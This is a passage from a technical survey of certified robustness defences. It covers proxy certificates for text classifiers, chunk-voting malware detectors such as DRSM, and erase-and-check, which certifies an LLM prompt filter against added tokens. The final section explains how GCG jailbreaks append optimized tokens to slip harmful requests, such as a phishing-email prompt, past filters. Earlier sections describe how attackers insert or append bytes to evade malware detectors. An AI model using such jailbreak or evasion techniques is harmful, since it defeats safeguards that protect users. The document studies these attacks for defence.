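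Each of these certificates takes 5,000 runs of the language model per text. In the *AdaptDel* experiments, on one Nvidia A100 graphics card, RanMASK took between 9 and 15 seconds per text, and the three deletion methods took between 1.8 and 4.8 seconds. AdaptDel+ also needs a one-time calibration of 8 to 12 hours per dataset.

Most texts that a classifier receives have not been attacked, so the effort is largely wasted. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore replace the certificate with a quick test that they call a proxy certificate. It approximates only the certificate's yes-or-no answer at one chosen radius. The steps are:

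1. Collect a few hundred unlabeled texts (200 to 500 in the experiments on images) of the kind the classifier will receive, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Draw one reduced copy of each text that fails, and record the score that the model gives to the text's label.
3. Set a threshold so high that only a small share of the calibration texts both fail the certificate and score above it. The limit is 5%, lowered to allow for what an attacker can do to the score.
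4. In use, choose the label by a vote over 50 copies, then draw one more copy and approve the label if its score is above the threshold.

A decision takes 51 runs, while the full certificate in these experiments takes 2,000. Calibration also takes 2,000 runs per text, and the savings offset this once the number of new texts roughly equals the number of calibration texts.

The proxy provides a weaker guarantee, called a marginal guarantee. An ordinary smoothing certificate is wrong with probability at most 5% for each text, however unusual the text is. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future texts will both be approved and have a label that an attacker has flipped, so errors can concentrate in one topic or in a rare kind of message. The guarantee also assumes that the original texts, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration texts. Zargarbashi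 and colleagues suggest using the proxy where a known error rate is acceptable, such as for auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs to run the full certificate on.

The text experiment uses AG News, with CERT-ED as the full certificate, which covers any kind of edit. The proxy is meant to cover inserted words.

| Words | Approved by full certificate | Approved by proxy | Measured false approvals |
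|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The 5% limit applies to wrong approvals as a share of all texts, not just the approved ones. At four words, the proxy approves 10.3% of texts, so nearly half of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. At five words, it approves 4.5%, so all of them could be wrong.

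The measured rates also suggest that the experiment used the insertion formula as printed, which protects against deleted words. The correct limit for step 3 against an attacker who deletes r words is 5% × p_del^r. The clean accuracy of about 92% suggests a deletion rate of about 90%, for which the formula gives 4.5%, 4.1% and 3.6% for one, two and three words, almost exactly the measured rates. This calibration cannot work against insertions. One inserted word survives in 10% of the copies, and in the worst case the model gives all of those a high score. That already exceeds the 5% limit, so a correct calibration would have to refuse every text.

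If a text fails the proxy check, the full certificate can still be computed for it. This recovers the approvals that the proxy misses but loses much of the saving in runs. On AG News, the combination would take about 620 runs per text at a radius of one word and about 1,540 at three words.

Ordinary certificates with fewer copies are a serious alternative for short texts. At a deletion rate of 90%, if 45 of 50 fresh copies vote for the chosen label, the lower bound on its vote share is 0.80, which is enough to certify robustness to three edits of any kind. Choosing the label takes another 50 copies, for a total of 100 runs, about twice as many as the proxy needs. The guarantee holds for each text separately.

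## DRSM: majority voting over fixed chunks of an executable

Chunk voting needs no sampling because the defender classifies every copy in a small, fixed set. However, its guarantee is useful mainly against an attacker who confines all changes to one contiguous block.

### Patches on images

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, developed this defence for images. Their attacker may repaint one square patch anywhere in a picture. Scattered masking works poorly against such a patch. In their example, the picture has 8 × 8 pixels, the patch covers 3 × 3, and each copy keeps four pixels. If those four are chosen at random, 46.3% of the copies contain at least one pixel of the patch. Keeping a 2 × 2 block instead lowers the share to 25%, because only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch.

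Keeping neighbouring pixels together also allows far fewer possible copies than choosing pixels independently. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, but only 784 positions for a block and 28 for a vertical band. Levine and Feizi classify the copy for every position, so they can compute the vote exactly and the guarantee has no error rate α.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 of the bands of width s. With 4-pixel bands, a 5-pixel patch overlaps 8 of the 32 bands in a CIFAR-10 image, which has one band starting at each column. Each of those 8 votes could switch from the winning class to a rival, cutting the lead by 2, so a lead of 17 votes guarantees that the patch can't change the prediction. A lead of 16 is enough if the winning class also wins ties. The certificate takes 32 runs of the base classifier, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomized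 ablation.

With exact counts, the base classifier can also decline to vote on a band that contains nothing useful, such as the black margin of a digit. Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches with and without this option, and with randomly sampled bands:

| Dataset | All bands, may decline to vote | All bands, must vote | Sampled bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 22.2% | 16.3% |
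| CIFAR-10 | 58.1% | 57.4% | 50.4% |

Exact counting alone gained about six or seven points on both datasets. Allowing abstentions helped a lot on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where every band shows part of a scene.

### One vote per chunk

Saha and colleagues applied the idea to programs in DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv), which reads 2 MB, like the original MalConv. A file has only one dimension, so DRSM uses runs of consecutive bytes instead of bands. Runs suit this setting because, as Gibert and colleagues point out, attackers usually put a payload in a specific place in an executable instead of changing bytes all over it.

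Levine and Feizi's method would run the network about two million times on a 2 MB file, once for each possible window position. DRSM instead cuts the file into n non-overlapping chunks, each of w = 2 MB / n bytes. During training, each chunk has the label of the whole file. Saha and colleagues' published code trains a separate MalConv network for each chunk position. At test time, each network casts one vote, and a tie counts as malicious.

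This means the certificate takes little compute. DRSM-8, which uses eight chunks, runs eight networks on 256 KB each, so it processes about as many bytes as one run of plain MalConv. However, using so few positions makes the vote count coarser. A 64-byte patch that crosses a chunk boundary touches two of the eight chunks, or a quarter of the votes. With a 256 KB window at every position, it would touch only an eighth.

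### How many chunks a block can touch

A block of p bytes that starts exactly at a chunk boundary touches p/w chunks, rounded up. If it starts elsewhere, it can spill into one more. The number of chunks the attacker can touch is therefore at most

```
Δ = ceil(p/w) + 1
```

In the worst case, all Δ chunks voted malicious before the attack and vote benign after it. The malicious count falls by Δ and the benign count rises by Δ. A malicious file keeps its label if the malicious votes still at least equal the benign ones, which gives the condition

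```
malicious file:   malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ
benign file:      benign votes    > malicious votes + 2Δ
```

The second inequality is strict because a benign file loses its label in a tie. For DRSM-8, with chunks of 256 KB, the conditions require these votes if all eight chunks contain data:

| Size of the changed block | Chunks touched (Δ) | Malicious votes needed | Benign votes needed |
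|---|---|---|---|
| up to 256 KB | 2 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| up to 512 KB | 3 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| up to 768 KB | 4 | 8 of 8 | impossible |

Suppose seven chunks of a malicious file vote malicious and one votes benign. Overwriting a 200 KB block can change at most two votes, so the worst result is 5–3 and the file keeps its label whatever the new bytes are. A 600 KB block could touch four chunks and bring the vote to 3–5, so DRSM can't certify the file against an overwrite of that size.

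The formula overstates how many chunks the smallest attacks can touch. One overwritten byte can touch only one chunk, but the formula gives two. It also gives two for an edit confined to the headers, which normally touches only one because the headers take up a small part of the first chunk. Saha and colleagues start their measurements at two chunks, so they do not report the higher certified accuracy that DRSM would have against such edits.

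### Training data and the PACE collection

All the networks started as a MalConv model that the security company Endgame had trained on Ember, a collection of 800,000 programs from 2017. Saha and colleagues trained them further on VTFeed and a new collection, PACE (Publicly Accessible Collection of Executables), then tested them only on PACE files.

The DRSM paper introduces PACE, a dataset of benign programs, because copyright prevents most researchers from sharing such programs and benign software changes over time. A MalConv model trained on Ember and VTFeed was 98.91% accurate on VTFeed's test files but labelled 12.22% of the benign PACE files as malicious.

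The benign part of PACE has about 15,500 programs, which Saha and colleagues collected from free download sites in August 2022. About half came from SourceForge, and CNET was the next largest source. (The published counts for the individual sources add up to 16,568, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total, so one of them is probably a misprint.) They release web addresses and MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, instead of the programs, so anyone who rebuilds the dataset can tell if a site has replaced a file but may not be able to get the original. A second version, from September 2023, lists 18,500 files.

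The malicious files come from VirusShare, so PACE has the same weakness as Sleipnir2: its two classes come from different sources.

### More chunks, weaker votes

Plain MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.61% on the PACE test files. The table gives the results for the six versions of DRSM. Saha and colleagues highlight the certified accuracy with two chunks under attack, but this covers a block of up to 512 KB in DRSM-4 and only about 85 KB in DRSM-24. The last two columns therefore compare the versions at equal block sizes, using the published result for the number of chunks a block of that size can touch.

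| Version | Chunk size | Clean accuracy | Certified, two chunks | Certified, 200 KB block | Certified, 500 KB block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM-8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
| DRSM-12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| DRSM-16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| DRSM-20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 47.1% | 21.8% |
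| DRSM-24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.1% | 21.3% |

At equal block sizes, adding chunks helps less, and less consistently. Against a 200 KB block, DRSM-12 and DRSM-16 do worse than DRSM-8 because the block can touch three of their chunks but only two of DRSM-8's. At 500 KB, every version with at least eight chunks certifies between 17% and 24% of files. Saha and colleagues write that their models certify 37% to 64% of files against a 200 KB change, but their detailed results for the test set give 12% to 47%.

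Clean accuracy falls as chunks become smaller because each vote uses less evidence. Suppose a 2 MB program contains 100 KB of malicious code and the rest is ordinary libraries and images. In DRSM-4, the malicious code is in one or two of the four chunks, and two votes are enough for a malicious label. In DRSM-24, it is in two or three of the 24 chunks, and a malicious label needs twelve votes, so at least nine chunks without malicious code would have to vote malicious because of some incidental feature. Majority voting also gives a chunk of image data as much weight as the chunk with the headers. Saha and colleagues list this as a limitation, since headers generally matter more for classification.

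Small chunks may not be the whole explanation, however. An early version of the same work, *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reported a clean accuracy of 99.42% and a certified accuracy of 62.32% with chunks of only 10 KB. That version describes a single network for all chunks and a much smaller dataset of 13,040 files, which may have been easier to classify. Training one network per position may also have hurt the later versions, since the networks for the last positions can learn only from long files.

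### Short files

Many programs are much smaller than 2 MB, so some of their chunks contain only padding. The networks label these chunks roughly at random, so Saha and colleagues leave them out of the vote. A short file therefore has fewer votes, which limits how large its lead can be. To withstand changes to two chunks, a malicious file needs a lead of four votes, so it must have data in at least four chunks. A benign file must have data in at least five.

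Under this rule, DRSM-4 can certify a malicious file only if the file is longer than 1.5 MB and all four votes are malicious. It cannot certify any benign file, so its 12.2% consists entirely of malicious files. The minimum length for a malicious file is just over 768 KB with DRSM-8 and just over 256 KB with DRSM-24. A typical Sleipnir2 program of about 250 KB would be too short for any of the six versions to certify.

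Using more chunks therefore raises certified accuracy by reducing the share of votes that one block can affect and by giving more files enough votes to qualify for certification. The published figures do not separate the two effects, but file length is probably an important limit, since half of the files remain uncertified even in DRSM-24.

*Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers* (Lee, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, changes how DRSM uses its networks on small files and reports higher clean and certified accuracy than the original. It also adapts PatchCleanser, an image defence that masks part of the input and classifies the rest. The adapted version certifies some files against blocks too large for the improved DRSM.

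### Hundreds of kilobytes in one place

When the vote lead is large enough, DRSM-8 certifies a file against changes to a 256 KB block, about 1,900 times the 137 edits that RS-Del certifies for a typical Sleipnir2 file. But RS-Del's edits can be anywhere in the file, while DRSM's certificate depends on how many chunks contain a change, since changing one byte can flip a chunk's vote just as changing 256 KB can. Even if all 24 chunks of a malicious file vote malicious in DRSM-24, the certificate covers at most 12 overwritten bytes when each is in a different chunk, because a thirteenth could make the vote 11–13.

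RS-Del also certifies many more files against small changes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it certified 91% of files against 128 edits. DRSM's best result with two chunks under attack is 54%, and it would be the same for a 64-byte patch that crosses a chunk boundary as for an 80 KB patch. The two detectors were tested on different files, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

The choice between RS-Del and DRSM depends on the attack. Appending 10 KB of junk is far beyond RS-Del's budget but easy for DRSM to cover. Changing a few bytes in each of many sections is within RS-Del's budget but hard for DRSM to cover. Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately changes every chunk. They say such an attacker would have to know the chunk size and find bytes in each chunk that can safely change, which they call challenging but not infeasible. Their own threat model gives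 the attacker full knowledge of the base classifier, so the chunk size is no real obstacle.

### Which added bytes the count covers

Saha and colleagues state that their attacker may change existing bytes or "add (append or insert) extra bytes" within one contiguous part of the file. The proof covers appended bytes but not insertions in general, because it assumes that every chunk outside the changed block stays the same.

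In this example, DRSM-8 divides a malicious 1,100 KB program into four full chunks and a fifth with 76 KB of data, and all five votes are malicious. The table shows the worst result each change could produce.

| Change | Chunks affected | Worst vote (malicious–benign) | Label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the DOS header | 1 | 4–1 | yes |
| Overwrite one 200 KB block | 2 | 3–2 | yes |
| Overwrite one byte in each of three chunks | 3 | 2–3 | no |
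| Append 200 KB | 1 changed, 1 new | 4–2 | yes |
| Append any amount | 1 changed, up to 3 new | 4–4 | yes |
| Insert 512 bytes after the first 800 KB | 2 | 3–2 | yes |
| Insert 512 bytes after the DOS header | 5 | 0–5 | no |

Appending bytes can create chunks that did not vote before. A new chunk can add a benign vote but can't remove a malicious one, so it reduces the lead by at most one, while a changed chunk can reduce it by two. The condition with 2Δ is therefore still sufficient for appended bytes, but stricter than necessary. For this program, it gives no certificate against an append of 900 KB, although no append can change the label. The detector reads only 2 MB, so the attacker can gain at most four votes, enough only for a tie, which counts as malicious.

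The count also covers filling slack space, because the new bytes replace zeros and nothing moves. However, the attacker often needs several gaps, and each gap in a different chunk can change another vote. Adding a new section at the end of the file also changes the first chunk, because the section needs an entry in the section table. If the table has room for the entry, a 200 KB section brings the vote to 3–3 at worst, and the program keeps its label. If not, the headers have to grow and everything after them moves.

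The 512 bytes inserted after the DOS header shift everything that follows, so all five chunks change, although the formula counts only two. An insertion is safe only if the vote lead is large enough to withstand changes to every chunk from that point to the end of the file. For this program, the insertion must come after the first 768 KB and be too small to create a new chunk. Inserting exactly one chunk's worth of bytes doesn't avoid the problem, because each old chunk then goes to the network trained for the next position.

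After a 512-byte insertion, each full chunk after the first keeps more than 99% of its old bytes, so most of the networks may well vote as before, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. In tests by Saha and colleagues, extending the DOS header fooled DRSM-8 on 78% of the malicious programs, more than any other attack they ran. A draft of the DRSM paper classed this attack as fully within the threat model. The published version classes it as partly within the model and suggests that the shifted bytes explain its success. As a remedy, it proposes extracting the program's sections and training a separate classifier on each, so that a longer header would not change the other sections' votes.

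## Aligned chunks: certifying content inserted into an executable

DRSM gives no guarantee when an attacker inserts 512 bytes after the DOS header, because the insertion changes the contents of every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues address this problem with a form of chunk voting in the 2024 paper where they call RS-Del's 128-byte budget insufficient. Their chunks are much smaller than DRSM's, from 512 to 4,096 bytes, and the detector first pads the headers and every section with zeros until the length of each is a multiple of the chunk size. Inserted content then mostly fills its own chunks and leaves the surrounding chunks unchanged.

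### How padding keeps the old chunks intact

Gibert and colleagues train a single network. They keep one chunk from a random position in each training file and give it the label of the whole file. To classify a file, the detector pads it, cuts it into consecutive chunks and runs the network on each one. It then returns the majority label, treating a tie as malicious.

Take a small program with 1,024 bytes of headers, 9,728 bytes of code and 2,560 bytes of data. With chunks of 4,096 bytes, the padded headers fill one chunk (H), the code three (T1 to T3) and the data one (D). The attacker adds a section with 512 bytes of content between the code and the data:

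```
original   H    T1   T2   T3   D
altered    H*   T1   T2   T3   P    D
```

P is the new chunk. H* is the header chunk, which changes because the section table must list the new section. The other four chunks are unchanged. Without padding, the data would have moved by 512 bytes relative to the chunk boundaries.

D has also moved from fifth place to sixth, but its vote stays the same because a single network classifies every chunk regardless of position, whereas DRSM uses separate networks.

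Padding matters for the larger chunks, but with 512-byte chunks it usually adds nothing. File alignments are normally powers of two from 512 upwards, so the headers and sections of an ordinary program already take up multiples of 512 bytes. In that case, the single network is enough to keep the old votes unchanged.

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023), used the same vote but certified robustness only to patches and appended bytes.

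### Two margins

The lead is the malicious votes minus the benign votes. As in DRSM, a patch of p bytes can affect up to Δ = ceil(p/z) + 1 chunks of size z, and each affected chunk can reduce the lead by up to two votes.

A new chunk costs only one, so Gibert and colleagues require half the margin for inserted content:

```
patch:       malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ
insertion:   malicious votes ≥ benign votes + Δ
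```

A 250 KB malicious program has 500 chunks of 512 bytes. If 400 vote malicious and 100 benign, the lead is 300. For a patch, Δ can be at most 150, which allows 149 chunks' worth of bytes, or 74.5 KB. For an insertion, Δ can be 300, which allows 149.5 KB.

If the attacker uses several payloads of sizes p₁ to p_K, Δ becomes the sum of ceil(p_i/z) + 1 over all of them. With 512-byte chunks, one payload of 10,000 bytes gives Δ = 21, and ten payloads of 1,000 bytes give Δ = 30. Splitting a payload reduces the defender's margin somewhat, but far less than in DRSM, where each extra location can take away one of at most 24 votes.

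Small chunks also give useful guarantees against scattered single-byte changes. The formula assumes each payload can change two chunks, but one overwritten byte can change only one. In the 250 KB program with 400 malicious votes, overwriting 150 bytes in 150 different chunks brings the vote to 250–250 at worst, and a tie counts as malicious. RS-Del certified 137 edits for a typical program of about that size. The chunk guarantee weakens for smaller files because they have fewer chunks. A 20 KB program has 40 chunks and can withstand at most 20 scattered bytes, while RS-Del's ceiling is the same for every length. RS-Del also covers bytes inserted in the middle of a section, which would shift every later chunk in that section.

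Padding can make the patch formula slightly undercount the chunks a patch touches when chunks are larger than the file alignment. A 600-byte patch could cover the last 44 bytes of one section, a whole 512-byte section and the first 44 bytes of the next. With 4,096-byte chunks, padding puts these three pieces into three different chunks, but the formula gives two. With 512-byte chunks, the formula correctly gives three.

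### One vote short

The published proof for insertions has a gap. It shows that the malicious count and the benign count each change by at most Δ, then repeats the argument for patches with Δ in place of 2Δ. But if one count could fall by Δ while the other rose by Δ, the lead would fall by 2Δ. The smaller margin needs a separate count of old and new chunks:

```
lead needed = 2 × (old chunks changed) + (chunks added)
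```

Consider a 1,000-byte file with no padding between its parts. With 512-byte chunks, it has one full chunk and one of 488 bytes. Both vote malicious, so the lead is two. An attacker appends 512 bytes, for which Δ = 2, and the published condition certifies the file. The first 24 appended bytes go into the second chunk, and the other 488 form a third. In the worst case, the second chunk switches to benign and the third votes benign, so the label flips with one malicious vote and two benign votes. The second chunk's switch reduces the lead by two and the third chunk's vote reduces it by one, for a total reduction of three.

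The padding step closes this gap for a file that ends with its last section. The detector pads that section to 1,024 bytes, so all 512 appended bytes go into a new chunk and the worst vote is 2–1. In general, appending p bytes adds ceil(p/z) chunks and changes no existing ones, so the published margin is one vote larger than necessary.

The gap remains if the original file has an overlay that ends partway through a chunk. The detector cannot determine where the old overlay stops and the appended bytes begin, so the new bytes share a chunk with old ones. Inserting content before an existing overlay is worse, because it can shift the whole overlay.

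### When the attacker edits the section table

The theorem covers files that differ from the original only in the payload. An append needs no other change, but a new or longer section also requires edits to the executable's section table. Each header chunk that contains such an edit can switch its vote. The table gives the lead a malicious file needs against one payload, where k = ceil(p/z) and the published condition requires k + 1.

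| Change | Old chunks changed | Chunks added, at most | Lead needed | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append to a file without an overlay | 0 | k | k | sufficient |
| Append to an overlay that ends partway through a chunk | 1 | k | k + 2 | one vote short |
| New section, edits in one header chunk | 1 | k | k + 2 | one vote short |
| New section, edits in two header chunks | 2 | k | k + 4 | three votes short |
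| Longer section that ended partway through a chunk, edits in one header chunk | 2 | k | k + 4 | three votes short |

With several new sections, the formula leaves one spare vote per payload, and these votes can offset the header edits. Ten new sections leave ten spare votes, and edits in two header chunks use four of them.

The shortfall is small compared with what padding gains. In the DRSM example, 512 bytes inserted after the DOS header of a 1,100 KB program could flip all five votes. With 512-byte chunks, the same program has about 2,200 votes. If its headers take up 1,024 bytes, the insertion changes two header chunks and adds a third but leaves the section chunks unchanged, so a lead of five votes is enough to certify the prediction.

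All of this assumes that the section table is accurate. The padding step reads section boundaries from the table, and the attacker controls the table. Suppose the detector uses 4,096-byte chunks and the attacker adds a 40-byte entry that points 512 bytes into a 900 KB code section. If the padding step treats that point as the start of a section, it inserts 3,584 zero bytes before it. This changes the contents of all 225 chunks of the code section, so all 225 votes could flip even though the attacker inserted no payload.

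Whether this works depends on whether Windows still runs the program and on how the padding step treats overlapping sections, which Gibert and colleagues do not discuss. A certificate for the whole detector would have to cover the parser as well as the vote. With 512-byte chunks, a simpler remedy is to ignore the table and cut the file every 512 bytes. The sections of a working program with an ordinary alignment can then move only by multiples of 512 bytes, which leaves their chunks intact. This would not help with programs that use an unusually small alignment.

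### Results on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues tested the defence on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which left 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious programs, and split them by date, with the newest files used for testing. The three networks they used were MalConv; its successor MalConvGCT, which uses context from the whole input to suppress parts of it; and AvastConv, which has four convolutional layers with short filters.

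With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's clean accuracy was 96.06%, compared with 96.96% when it read whole files. Accuracy fell by 1.0 points for MalConvGCT and 2.5 for AvastConv. The detectors use a plain majority vote and the paper reports accuracy without fixing a false alarm rate, so these figures are not directly comparable with RS-Del's, which were measured with the false alarm rate held to 0.5%.

The paper gives certified accuracy for patches and insertions as a percentage of the original file's size. The results for MalConv with 512-byte chunks are easiest to read side by side:

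| Correct chunk votes needed | Patch size | Certified accuracy | Inserted content | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just over 60% | 10% | 93.49% | 20% | 93.68% |
| just over 70% | 20% | 88.21% | 40% | 88.49% |
| just over 75% | 25% | 85.15% | 50% | 85.57% |
| just over 80% | 30% | 80.46% | 60% | 81.78% |
| just over 90% | 40% | 62.49% | 80% | 65.08% |
| just over 95% | 45% | 40.26% | 90% | 43.06% |
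| more than 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two halves nearly agree because a patch can reduce the lead by two votes per chunk and an insertion by only one, so an insertion twice as large needs almost the same lead. Both measure how one-sided the chunk votes are. For about 85% of the test files, more than three quarters of the 512-byte chunks get the correct label.

The zeros follow from the formulas. For a file with n chunks, a patch of half the file gives 2Δ = n + 2, and an insertion as large as the file gives Δ = n + 1. Both exceed n, the largest lead a file can have. A unanimous file would survive an append of exactly its own size because the result is a tie, but one more benign chunk would give benign the majority. Gibert and colleagues call this the main weakness of the method, and detection fell sharply in their tests with payloads of that size.

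Comparing the figures also shows that the missing vote has little effect here. Certifying a patch requires at least one more vote than the published condition for an insertion twice the size. If both sets of results rest on the same chunk votes, the patch figure is therefore a lower limit for an insertion condition that includes the missing vote. Certified accuracy for insertions of 50% would then be between 85.15% and 85.57%. With 4,096-byte chunks, which give each file fewer votes, the range would be wider, from 79.48% to 83.62%. Edits in two header chunks would lower the figures a little more.

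Larger chunks generally did worse at large budgets. Against a patch of 40%, certified accuracy for the three networks was between 42% and 49% with 4,096-byte chunks, compared with 58% to 62% with 512-byte chunks. This is mainly because small files yield too few large chunks. A 10,000-byte program has 20 chunks of 512 bytes but only three of 4,096, and a patch certificate needs at least four votes. MalConvGCT, however, did best with 1,024-byte chunks.

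Some of the differences are probably noise from training. MalConv's clean accuracy was 92.90% with 1,024-byte chunks and above 95% with both smaller and larger ones. AvastConv with 512-byte chunks scored 86.89% on the validation files and 96.24% on the newer test files, so the months the files come from can matter more than the chunk size. MalConvGCT with 4,096-byte chunks has a reported clean accuracy of 93.26% and a certified accuracy of 95.10% against a 1% insertion, but these figures cannot both be right for the same files.

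Certified accuracy for payloads of a fixed size was measured on a smaller set of 500 malicious programs, on which MalConv with 512-byte chunks had a clean accuracy of 96.8%. Its certified accuracy was 95.4% for 10,000 bytes spread over slack space and the end of the file, 96.6% for 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, and 81.6% for a combination of several kinds of insertion.

The certificate requires no computation beyond the chunk votes. MalConv with 512-byte chunks took 0.054 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, about four times as long as plain MalConv. The other two networks, which used larger chunks, took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, roughly ten times as long as their plain versions. Training also takes little computation because the network reads only one chunk of each file at a time.

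### Why the figures are so much higher than DRSM's

DRSM's best certified accuracy is 54%, and for a 200 KB block its versions range from 12% to 47%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 88% that Gibert and colleagues report for a patch of 20%, because the two sets of results measure different things.

Much of the gap comes from the way the papers state the budget. A 20% budget is about 200 KB for a 1 MB file but only 10 KB for a 50 KB file. Saha and colleagues use the same number of bytes for every file. A 200 KB block is 80% of a 250 KB program, and no majority vote over chunks can certify that. To be certifiable against a 200 KB patch, a malicious file has to be at least 401 KB long with 512-byte chunks and just over 597 KB with DRSM-24. Against an 80 KB patch, the minimum lengths are 161 KB and just over 256 KB. Small chunks still help when the budget is measured in bytes,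 but their advantage is much smaller than in the headline figures.

Short files account for another part. A 250 KB program produces too few votes for any version of DRSM to certify it, but it produces 500 votes with 512-byte chunks. Lee reports gains from changing how DRSM handles small files, which fits this explanation.

The chunk votes also seem to be better. DRSM's clean accuracy fell to 90% with 85 KB chunks, while Gibert and colleagues kept 96% with chunks about 170 times smaller. It is surprising that 512 bytes can identify malware so reliably, since a malicious program normally contains a lot of ordinary material. One possible reason is that the 57,293 malicious files in BODMAS come from only 581 families, an average of about 99 files each. Chunks of a test file may therefore closely match chunks from older members of its family. The paper's pictures of chunk scores give some support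 to this explanation, because files from the same family produce similar pictures. No published experiment tests how much of the accuracy depends on such matches.

Ponte and colleagues provide the closest thing to a comparison on equal data. They trained both kinds of chunk voting on their set of about 600,000 programs, cutting files either into chunks of a fixed size, for example 32,768 bytes, or into a fixed number of parts, for example 12. For each of the four networks, the two F1 scores were within 0.02 of each other, and all were between 0.93 and 0.96. This suggests that the data explain much of the difference in clean accuracy between the original papers. The benchmark does not include certified accuracy for either method, so it is unclear whether the same is true of the certificates.

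### Work since 2024

The defence has no journal version. Gibert and colleagues list the paper as a 2024 preprint on its web page, and Ponte and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the defence, still cited the paper as a preprint in July 2026.

A related journal article, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De) Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), uses a different method. It takes a vote over a fixed number of chunks, which are either neighbouring or taken from random positions. The chunk size is a percentage of the file's length, so an attacker who adds bytes also changes the chunk size. This moves every boundary, and the margin for insertions can no longer be derived by counting.

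Ponte and colleagues also tested chunks of a fixed size on their newer programs, from 2019 to 2022. The table gives F1 scores, again with only the plain networks tuned to a 1% false alarm rate:

| Network | Test files from the training period, plain | With fixed-size chunks | Files from 2019–2022, plain | With fixed-size chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
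| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Three of the four networks did worse on the newer files with chunk voting than without it. The exception was AvastStyleConv, whose plain version had trained badly. These scores don't support the paper's suggestion that chunk voting helps over time because it gives more weight to headers, which change less from year to year than code does.

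## Erase-and-check: certifying a prompt filter against added tokens

A developer can put a filter in front of a language model to catch harmful requests before the model answers them. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the filter or the model's own refusals. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automates one kind of jailbreak by appending a string of tokens to a request and using the target model's gradients to keep replacing them until the jailbreak works. The string usually looks like gibberish and may be only 20 tokens long.

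Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, adapted GCG to attack a small filter they had trained. The filter caught every unmodified harmful test request, but none after GCG added 20 tokens. Their defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and is certified against every addition up to a chosen length.

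### One erased version is the original

The developer picks a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. The filter then checks the prompt as received and every version with up to d tokens erased, and erase-and-check labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. In the simplest setting, the attacker can add tokens only at the end, so the erasing also starts from the end. Here d is 4, and each word counts as one token:

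```
as received   Write a phishing email for bank customers lantern thus ordinary
1 erased      Write a phishing email for bank customers lantern thus
2 erased      Write a phishing email for bank customers lantern
3 erased      Write a phishing email for bank customers
4 erased      Write a phishing email for bank
```

The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends a tokens to it, where a is at most d.
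2. Erasing the last a tokens gives back P exactly, and erase-and-check tests that version because a is at most d.
3. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

Certified detection, the share of harmful prompts that the defence is sure to catch after any such attack, therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. This rate is the same for every d and can be measured without adversarial prompts. By the same argument, erase-and-check with a randomized filter catches the altered prompt at least as often as the filter catches the original.

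For a deterministic filter, the certificate implies that if a harmful request with up to d added tokens passes erase-and-check, the filter would also have missed the request without those tokens.

The guarantee is stated for added tokens, but an attacker types characters, which may not form separate tokens. If the attacker splits a token by inserting text in the middle of a word, the guarantee still holds, because erase-and-check turns the remaining pieces back into text before running the filter. The guarantee can fail if the attacker types letters directly after the last word. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, may merge them with the original letters into a single token, and then no erased version exactly matches the original prompt. The filter would probably still flag a version that differs by part of a word, but the proof does not guarantee this.

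### The number of versions

If an attacker can add tokens elsewhere in the prompt, there are more versions to check. The table gives the number of versions for a received prompt of n tokens, including the unerased one.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check | n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to d tokens at the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block of up to d tokens, anywhere | about n × d | 1,811 |
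| Two blocks of up to d tokens each | about (n × d)² / 2 | about 1.3 million |
| Up to d separate tokens, anywhere | all choices of up to d tokens out of n | about 7 × 10^20 |

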